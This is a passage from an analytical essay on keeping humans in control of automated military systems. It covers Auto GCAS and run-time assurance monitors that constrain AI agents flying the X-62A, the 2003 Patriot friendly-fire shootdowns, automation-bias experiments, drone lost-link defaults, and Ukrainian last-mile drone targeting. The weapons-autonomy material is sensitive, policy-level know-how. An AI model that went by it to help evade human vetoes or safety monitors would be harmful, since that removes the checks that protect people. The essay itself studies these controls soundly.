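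The override is still of limited use in the emergencies the system was built for. An unconscious pilot can neither cancel nor approve a recovery, so it has to go ahead by default. The Arizona student would have died if the system had waited for approval. A conscious pilot can cancel, but one who wrongly does so as the recovery begins may have less than 1.5 seconds to reconsider.

This arrangement also works because an unneeded climb usually just spoils an attack run, while failing to climb when necessary kills the pilot. Automatic action is therefore far easier to justify in Auto GCAS than in a system that fires a weapon.

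### Run-time assurance and the Simplex design

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, a method for keeping a machine safe when nobody has fully verified its controller. In the version called Simplex, a monitor switches from the main controller to a simpler backup when the machine reaches a safety boundary. The main controller can be a neural network, but in Auto GCAS it is the pilot, and the backup is the roll and pull-up.

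The boundary has to lie some way before the accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but its brakes can no longer save it. Suppose that a car is a distance *d* from the wall, approaches at speed *v*, and can slow down by at most one unit of speed per unit of time. It needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop, so it is safe only if

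*v*² ≤ 2*d*

At a distance of 8 units, the highest safe speed is 4. Each time the main controller issues a command, the monitor calculates the position and speed the car would have a moment later. If braking from there would still stop the car in time, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise it applies the brakes. The car stays safe because each check guarantees that braking will still work at the next one. For an aircraft there may be no such simple formula, so the computer simulates the recovery instead, as Auto GCAS does.

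This reasoning does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain a neural network without repeating the safety proof, provided that the monitor and backup stay the same. But the proof concerns a mathematical model, and it fails if the real machine behaves too differently. Boundaries can also conflict, for example when an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it might enter the forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground.

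### AI agents on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that software can fly it. In 2023, AI agents began flying it in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 as part of a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (El Cronista, *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*). In May 2024, an agent flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The test flights carry a human safety pilot who can take over (New Atlas, *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*).

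A detailed account of run-time assurance on this aircraft comes from tests in which a person, rather than an AI agent, was flying. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system called Guardrails over five flights in September 2024. Auto GCAS switches abruptly from the pilot to the backup, whereas Guardrails mixes their commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

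The computer simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and measures how close it would bring the aircraft to a limit. Far from any limit, λ, the backup's share of control, is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. λ rises smoothly as the margin shrinks and reaches one when no margin remains, giving the backup full control.

In one test the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick to exceed a 4g limit. The software capped the command, but the measured force went over the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took time to respond. The overshoot was harmless, but it shows why a real limit needs some margin beyond the calculated one. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points.

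Guardrails could treat an AI agent's commands the same way as a pilot's, but the override rules would differ from those in Auto GCAS. A pilot may know something the terrain map doesn't show, so there is a case for letting the pilot cancel a recovery. Giving an unverified agent the same power would defeat the purpose of the backup. The safety pilot, who supervises both the agent and the guardrails, should hold the stop command.

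The latest published results come from April 2026. An AI agent flew the X-62A into position to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The agent used live data from an infrared sensor on the aircraft, whereas earlier tests had typically used simulated data. Lockheed Martin, which developed the agent, doesn't report how often the safety pilot or an automatic backup had to intervene. In parallel flights, the Test Pilot School installed another developer's agent and tested stricter rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to its statement in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In July, Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that more F-16s adapted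 for AI agents had started test flights with pilots aboard.

On these flights, the safety pilot is on board and can override the agent even if the radio link is lost. An uncrewed aircraft that lost its link while flying with the same agent would have only the automatic backup, which can enforce only limits that engineers know how to specify, such as a minimum height or a maximum g. The agent could stay within those limits and still intercept the wrong aircraft.

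## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and experiments on human vetoes

Unlike an unneeded climb by Auto GCAS, a mistaken launch by a missile battery can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot surface-to-air missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Both times, operators were at the controls and had a way to stop the missile.

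### Why missile defence is automated

Guns that defend warships leave the least time for a human veto. Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, has an automatic mode in which it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without a further order. Suppose the gun can hit a missile from 1,500 metres, and the missile skims the sea at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. It covers that distance in five seconds. The veto in the earlier example took 19 seconds from warning to stop, so a sailor who starts judging a target when the gun is ready to fire will be too late. The crew mainly controls the gun by deciding when to switch it to automatic and when to switch it off because friendly aircraft are near.

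Patriot defends a larger area, against aircraft as well as missiles, and usually gives operators more time. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Army air defence, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, an operator can also abort a missile in flight. Automatic mode resembles a subroutine in the NATO model, with firing as the default action.

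A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works lower down, where the radar picture is cluttered and a classification is more likely to be wrong. Hawley's early studies suggested that Patriot's logic was too "brittle" for ordinary air threats because it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

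During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because intercepting Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles involved too many steps in too little time for people to take part directly. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident, relied on automatic mode and then reduced both the experience and the training of its crews. He had warned against this course in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has a personal interest in this explanation, although he reports that a senior specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

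### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming directly towards the battery. The battery challenged the object electronically and received no reply, and the crew fired. The missile hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

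Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft mainly by how it flew. Programmers had written very broad criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its airfield met those criteria. The British inquiry board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have corrected the error. In this system, a ground station or aircraft sends a signal and a friendly aircraft answers with a code. The coalition used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's IFF did not, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches and had no reason to suspect a fault. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the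 battery's equipment. The board believed the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a complete power failure on the aircraft would presumably have prevented it from answering in either mode.

Poor communications made the crew more dependent on the machine. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked data from outside the battery that might have shown a friendly aircraft returning home. In the NATO model's schema tier, an agent without such data has to wait, but the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may fire) allowed an isolated battery to fire in self-defence.

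The crew had about one minute to decide, which was plenty of time to withhold or cancel a shot, but everything on the display supported firing. The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been hard, because the crew believed that a missile was heading for them.

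It is not entirely clear whether this was a failed veto or a mistaken approval. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to fire and launched the missile, while Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The distinction may have mattered little for the Tornado, since an operator in either mode would have judged the target by the same wrong symbol and missing reply.

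American investigators put more weight on the fault in the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a report of US Central Command's findings, attributes the misidentification to the failed transponder and states that the crew followed existing procedures. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules of engagement, but listed those rules among eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, training and air route planning.

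### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders in effect improvised an approval step for launches. Hawley explains that they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission. UPI (2003) reported that he had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home. According to Central Command's account, summarized in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery near Karbala mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, where the staff made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that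 the battery itself was the target, and each report made the others seem more reliable.

Hawley instead writes that electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the error by producing a false ballistic missile track. If the same interference affected both batteries, their readings were not independent, and their agreement was much weaker evidence than the operators thought.

The tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The new PAC-3 interceptor, which destroys its target by colliding with it, turned on its seeker near the end of its flight and detected White's jet instead of a ballistic missile. White was killed.

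The Washington Post reports instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts may describe the same order, since an instruction to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to fire, but they differ on whether anyone knowingly decided to shoot. If Hawley is right, the commanders had added a human decision without making sure that the person making it knew its effect. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

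The operators could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it believed there was enough evidence after launch to end the engagement. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command announced that it would discipline nobody. The abort command was of little use because the director had only the missile's flight time to notice the launch, work out why it had happened and doubt a target that two batteries had reported.

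### Findings and changes

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) examined Patriot's performance in the war and identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as the task force had expected from training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air defence units also shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation, its displays and its software suited a heavy missile attack but not the war the coalition was fighting.

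Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries deployed, the task force estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations and the system made one fatal mistake per million, it would shoot at two friendly aircraft along with the nine missiles. This matches Hawley's count of two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18 percent. A system that rarely misidentifies an aircraft can therefore still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires.

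The task force asked for repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, and more operator control over major system actions. It also mentioned a third case of mistaken identity, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile site. The British side recommended checking every aircraft's IFF by radio after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

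After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017, however, Hawley wrote that training was still too short, that operators left their posts before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

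Extra training alone may not be enough. Major General Michael Vane of the Army's air defence centre described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring, and that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised weapon into a fully automatic one. US rules already required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in Hawley's experience developers and users were satisfied if there was a "warm body" at the controls.

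### Friendly fire since 2024

Similar information failures have since led to a shootdown that a person unambiguously ordered. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's crew misidentified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile during an attack by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group. The ship's data link had dropped out, and its IFF had failed intermittently without the sailors on watch knowing. Some people called to cease fire, but others ignored or did not hear them.

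Investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given everything he could have known. They also found that he had a poor picture of the situation and that his team could not help him regain a clear one. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they think something is wrong. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw the accident coming only when it was too late to prevent it.

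The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system on the Gettysburg and many other warships. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships. More than twenty years after the Defense Science Board's task force began work, friendly aircraft were again relying on an identification system with faults that their own side had not fixed.

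What happened over Kuwait in March 2026 is less certain. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during Iranian attacks, and that all six crew members ejected safely. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* cites later reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired the missiles, though neither government had confirmed this. If a fighter pilot did fire them, the incident shows how hard it is to identify aircraft in a crowded sky but reveals little about automated batteries.

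### Do people correct the machine?

Accident reports cannot show how often operators accept bad advice, because no one investigates the cases in which an operator corrects the computer. Experiments can count both outcomes. They also separate automation bias from the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement.

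Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

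In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and then either kept their answer or changed it. The advice supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and the experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was right. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice, for comparison.

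People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. The group with the most background is hard to study in the general public, though, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

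In May 2025, a second team repeated the experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After receiving advice, the cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time and the civilians 23 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may be the reason.

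The raw percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem. They combine advice from machines with advice from people, and good advice with bad, so a low figure could also come from ignoring a machine that was right. The cadets also identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 percent for the civilians. Guessing would have given about 50 percent, so the civilians had good reason to take advice from a well-tested system. Kahn and colleagues control for individual differences in their statistical tests, but acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. Horowitz also told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

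The task was easier than a Patriot operator's in that participants identified the aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, so they could compare the advice with their own judgment. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the computer's classification first and never saw the aircraft. The participants also did not think that a missile was about to hit them. Their willingness to disagree is therefore probably closer to an upper limit for such a crew than to a typical value.

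A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. A Patriot operator who has seen the computer classify thousands of tracks correctly has learned to trust it and has had little practice at catching its errors.

### Approval compared with veto

Neither experiment compared requiring human approval with allowing a human veto. Participants had to answer in every round, and no weapon fired if they stayed silent.

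| Situation | Approval (semi-automatic) | Veto (automatic) |
|---|---|---|
| The operator believes a false classification | The battery fires at a friend | The battery fires at a friend |
| The operator has doubts and does nothing | The friend survives | The battery fires at the friend |
| A real missile arrives and the operator is too slow | The missile gets through | The battery fires at the missile |
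| More targets arrive than the operator can judge | Some get no response | Some get a response that nobody has checked |

Requiring human approval therefore protects a friendly aircraft only if the operator has some doubt. It would not have saved White if the command centre did order the launch, and it did not save the jet that the Gettysburg shot down. It might have saved the Tornado if the crew had also followed a rule to wait as long as they safely could, because the computer would probably have corrected itself.

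Fear of blame may also affect operators differently under approval and veto. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the result is the same. An unsure operator who fears blame may therefore lean towards doing nothing, which holds fire under approval but lets the weapon fire under veto. This is only an inference from general psychology, but it suggests that the designer's choice of default may influence whether a nervous operator errs towards firing or holding fire.

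In a large attack, an operator may not have time to judge every target under either arrangement. Suppose that 12 missiles arrive within a minute and the operator needs ten seconds to judge each one, which leaves six unjudged. If the battery needs approval to fire, it never fires at those six. Under a veto arrangement, it fires at them with no human check, so the operator gives no protection to a friendly aircraft mistaken for one of them.

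### The cost of waiting

Defenders of fast automation point out that slow decisions also kill people. In 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, which prevented it from firing. It may not have had a clear shot anyway, so the case does not prove that automatic mode would have saved the sailors. The danger of responding too slowly is why US policy on autonomous weapons makes an exception for some supervised defensive systems.

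The Defense Science Board's task force judged eight of Patriot's nine ballistic-missile engagements in 2003 successful and the ninth probably so. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. According to Hawley, the Air Force's later requirement to request permission before firing effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time for a request. He considers it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

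People can also wrongly override a machine that is correct. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, more than died in the two Patriot shootdowns combined. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The choice of default depends on how often the classification is right and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a target classified as a missile really is one, *M* the harm if a real missile gets through, and *F* the harm if the battery hits a friend. If the operator has no further information and the interceptor always works, firing by default does less harm when

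*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Of the ten targets engaged as ballistic missiles in 2003, nine were real and one was White's jet. That makes *p* about 0.9, so firing by default was the better choice if a missile that got through would do more than a ninth of the harm of hitting a friendly aircraft. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the result clearly favours the defenders of automation. By contrast, the task force's summary mentions no real anti-radiation attack, only the Tornado, which suggests that this classification deserved much less trust and that the crew should have had much more time.

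An operator is useful when they can improve on *p*, for instance by learning from headquarters that friendly jets are returning. Hawley accepts that a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once, requires nearly autonomous operation, and he warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also defeat the machine's purpose. The task force wanted operators to have more control, but it also expected them to face missiles and aircraft at the same time in future wars, with more to check in less time.

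## What military drones do when the radio link is lost

Unlike a Patriot crew, whose orders normally reach the launcher, a drone operator may lose the radio link at any point in the flight because of jamming, interference or a damaged cable. Designers therefore give the drone a default action for a lost link, which puts its response in the NATO model's second tier, the semi-autonomous subroutine.

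### How a drone detects a lost link

The crew of an MQ-9A Reaper, a large American surveillance and strike drone, sends commands over a radio uplink and receives video and instrument readings over a downlink. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, on a 2023 crash in Japan, describes what happens when the uplink is lost. The flight computer first waits for a set "arming time" in case the signal returns. If it doesn't and the aircraft is low, the aircraft climbs on a preset heading, usually in line with the runway. At a preset altitude, it begins its emergency mission, a stored route that should bring it to a place where a crew can regain control.

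Designers have several defaults to choose from, and many aircraft combine them, as the Reaper does when it climbs before flying its route.

| Default action | Reason for choosing it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, usually by circling | The link may come back | The drone uses up fuel and gives the enemy time to find it |
| Climb | Height clears hills and improves radio reception | The drone may enter airspace that other aircraft are using |
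| Return | A crew near the base can recover the drone | The stored route may be out of date |
| Land on the spot | A small drone soon stops endangering other aircraft | The enemy may pick it up |
| Continue the mission | Jamming doesn't stop the task | The situation may have changed since the last order |
| Destroy itself | The enemy can't capture the drone or its software | A passing radio fault costs a sound aircraft |

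Sometimes a drone doesn't carry out its default lost-link behavior. On 31 January 2017 an RQ-7 Shadow, a 450-pound US Army surveillance drone, lost contact with its crew soon after its catapult launch in southern Arizona. The Army searched nearby and concluded that the aircraft had probably broken up. On 9 February a hiker found it in a tree near Denver. Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* reports that it had flown about 630 miles without control, far beyond its ground station's 77-mile range.

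The Shadow's software can send it back to its launch point, and Scharre told the newspaper that this programming might have failed. He thought it reasonable to suppose that the drone had kept flying on its last heading. The radar track only partly fits that explanation, because the drone flew east and then turned sharply north after crossing into New Mexico. The Army was still investigating and gave no cause, so the case is better evidence of how far a lost drone can travel than of what went wrong with its default. Later that year an older drone, an MQ-1 Predator flying from Incirlik in Turkey, lost its satellite link and crashed without attempting its emergency mission, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019).

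### A Reaper that flew an outdated route

A Reaper that crashed on 6 May 2017 had correctly carried out its default response to a lost link. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*, one crew controls the aircraft by satellite during the mission, and another, near the runway, uses a direct radio link for take-off and landing. When the landing crew takes over, it has to replace the stored emergency mission with its own.

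The pilot selected the menu option to send the new route while an instructor watched. His display showed a message confirming the transmission, but the aircraft never received the route. He later changed the route's altitude, which required sending it again, but investigators found no evidence that he did. He had also switched off the aircraft's satellite modem about two minutes after taking control, as landing crews commonly did to free the satellite crew for other work. After that, the satellite crew couldn't take back control unless the landing crew first turned the modem on again through its own uplink.

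As the Reaper made its final approach, another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power, and the interference cut off the downlink and made the landing crew's screens go fuzzy. Losing the downlink alone doesn't start the emergency mission, because the aircraft can still receive commands. The crew therefore followed the emergency procedure and switched off the uplink within about a minute to start the mission. This was a sensible way to get an aircraft they couldn't see onto a route they knew.

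The aircraft climbed past 12,500 feet and flew away from the airfield. The landing crew had set the emergency mission to begin at waypoint one, and the aircraft headed for waypoint one on the satellite crew's old list, far back in the mission area. During the flight home, the satellite crew had kept moving the route's starting point forward without deleting the waypoints behind it. The old route also kept the downlink transmitter off for its first several waypoints. The landing crew didn't know this and tried different antenna settings, a second ground station and commands sent blind, none of which could restore the picture while the transmitter was off.

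The Reaper, which had cost about $10.3 million, ran out of fuel two hours and 13 minutes after the crew lost the picture. Nobody was hurt.

Two hours is much longer than the minute the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado, but the extra time didn't help because nobody could get a command through. The aircraft's action depended entirely on information that one crew had stored before the handover, and the people supervising it expected a different route. The NATO model requires operators to know the defaults, and this crew thought they did, but they needed the aircraft to confirm which route it was holding. The flight computer could also have compared the length of the route with the remaining fuel, although it would then have needed a second default for routes that failed the check.

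### When the link comes back

The return of the link, which gives control back to the operator, can itself cause a crash, as it did at Kanoya Air Base in Japan in 2023.

The pilot landed a Reaper by hand and pulled the throttle back to idle, as the procedure required. Three seconds after touchdown, the uplink failed. The lost-link logic applied full power to take the aircraft away from the ground and anybody near the runway. It lifted off nine seconds later. Six seconds after that, the uplink came back and the aircraft reverted to the pilot's throttle setting, which was still at idle. It lost speed and stalled. The pilot then pushed the throttle fully forward but raised the nose too steeply, which made the stall worse, and the aircraft hit the runway 15 seconds after the link returned.

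An old lever position overrode the automatic climb, though nobody had decided to cancel it. The crew had about 15 seconds between losing the uplink and regaining it to prevent the accident. Standard practice was to match the throttle to the automatic setting or switch off the ground transmitter, and U.S. Air Force investigators faulted the crew for doing neither. The crew had experienced link trouble daily during that deployment and had discussed the emergency before flying.

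The design was also partly to blame. If the aircraft had been flying itself when the link failed, the returning signal would not have restored the manual throttle setting. The crew had planned an automatic landing but abandoned it because the aircraft was too high. It might be safer for the automatic climb to continue until the pilot deliberately takes over, but a pilot who needed to stop an automatic manoeuvre quickly would then have to take an extra step.

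Crews can also misjudge whether an aircraft is following their commands or its emergency mission. According to a U.S. Air Force report on a Predator crash in March 2016, the crew thought that both links had failed and that the aircraft was therefore flying its emergency mission. The uplink had in fact returned without their knowledge, and the aircraft was following an idle throttle setting, so it descended until it hit the ground.

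### Finishing an attack without the pilot

When an unarmed drone loses its link, the safest default is usually to fly to a location and do nothing else. Ukraine's armed forces use a far more aggressive default for some of their first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Most carry explosives and don't return. Russian jammers can cut the link as the drone nears its target, when the pilot needs it most.

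Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers call last-mile targeting, lets a drone continue towards its target after losing the radio link. According to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the pilot flies the drone, finds a target on the screen, such as a bunker, vehicle or soldier, and selects it. The software then follows the target in the camera picture and steers towards it. If jamming cuts the link after that, the drone continues using its own camera. This autonomous stretch covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

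Simpler tracking software follows a patch of pixels, and a shadow or a line of trees may break the lock. Newer versions recognise the target itself, so they can lock on again when it reappears. Neither kind needs data from outside the drone after the lock, so jamming the link doesn't stop the attack.

The pilot can break off the attack until the link fails, after which nobody can. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 1,000 metres in 36 seconds and 100 metres in less than four. Even with a perfect link, a pilot who noticed a child beside the vehicle at 100 metres would probably be too late to stop the attack.

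### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

The most widely quoted figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In it, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. One or two drones per target are then often enough, instead of eight or nine.

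These numbers come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the results. The numbers are also somewhat inconsistent. CSIS describes a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits only the top of the "before" range, since a rise from 10 to 70 percent would be sevenfold. Success can also mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than hitting a particular point on it. Units that receive the new equipment may differ from other units in skill or in the targets they attack.

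The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeated the CSIS figures in April 2026 without adding evidence for them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent with his products, but he called the results preliminary. Bondar herself suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

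A substantial gain is plausible because the software removes a known cause of failure, but the size of the gain is much less certain. A hit rate also doesn't measure how often the target a drone hit was the right one to attack.

### Deployment by late 2026

In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. The Kyiv Independent later described AI, mostly in the form of last-mile targeting, as fairly standard on FPV drones. The 2024 figure and the later description may be based on different definitions of AI, but prices had also fallen far enough for wide use. By April 2026 Azhnyuk's company was mass-producing a module that cost $50 to $100, and The Decoder named another system, VGI-9, as the most widely used. VGI-9 can follow vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour.

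Ukrainian units have also adopted drones that avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable instead of radio. The thin cable trails behind the drone and carries the pilot's commands and the video. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones now make up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so its share may not be typical. Still, its heavy use of these drones shows that terminal guidance hasn't made the link to the pilot unnecessary.

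A fibre-optic cable preserves human control better than terminal guidance does. With a cable, the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the last moments, whereas a drone using terminal guidance continues the attack after the pilot has lost that ability. But a cable has a fixed length and can snag or break, so a fibre-optic drone still needs a default action for when the link is lost.

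### Completing a chosen attack and choosing a new one

With last-mile targeting, a person has looked at a particular vehicle and decided to attack it. A drone that picks a new target after losing the link acts on its own classification, which nobody checks. US policy on autonomy in weapons makes a similar distinction for lost communications.

Some Ukrainian software approaches that line. The ZIR kit detects targets and locks on to them from a kilometre away, and its makers aim for full autonomy. CSIS reports that, without communications, the kit can use uploaded missions to find and destroy targets within a specified zone. It can recognise tanks, artillery, infantry, civilian cars and minivans. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that drones can tell a tank from a human, but that telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, remained an unsolved problem.

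Accounts of actual use conflict. CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that located, selected and engaged targets entirely by itself. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones choose targets, because they spend so much time over Russian cities. But a commentator in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, published around September 2026, reports seeing AI used for "target selection and recognition" in almost every long-range strike on Russian supply lines that Ukrainian units show. He may mean that the software finds a type of target that people specified before launch, which would still leave more of the choice to the software than a lock on one particular truck.

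Reacquisition makes it even harder to distinguish continuing an attack from choosing a new target. A drone might lock on to a green lorry, lose sight of it behind a barn, and resume the attack when a green lorry comes out the other side. If this is a different lorry, the drone has chosen a new target, even though its program records that it finished attacking the old one.

Circumstances can also change after a person chooses a target. In one test, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a civilian car serving as a practice target and passed the pictures to a cheaper attack drone, which used them to find the car. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes, but the operators did not intervene and it eventually reached the car. This technique could extend last-mile targeting to 100 kilometres or more. People would still choose the target, but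 a family might get into the car before the drone arrived.

### Limits that work without a message

A stop command is almost useless once the link fails, because it can't reach the drone. Human control matters earlier, when the pilot decides whether to lock on and the commander decides which default behavior to load. The link can also fail in only one direction. If a jammer near the drone blocks commands but not video, the pilot may watch an ambulance pull up beside the target and be unable to call off the attack.

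Designers can build some of the missing control into the drone beforehand. The simplest way is a time limit, after which the drone abandons the attack. It needs only a clock, and it also limits distance:

greatest distance after losing the link = speed × time allowed

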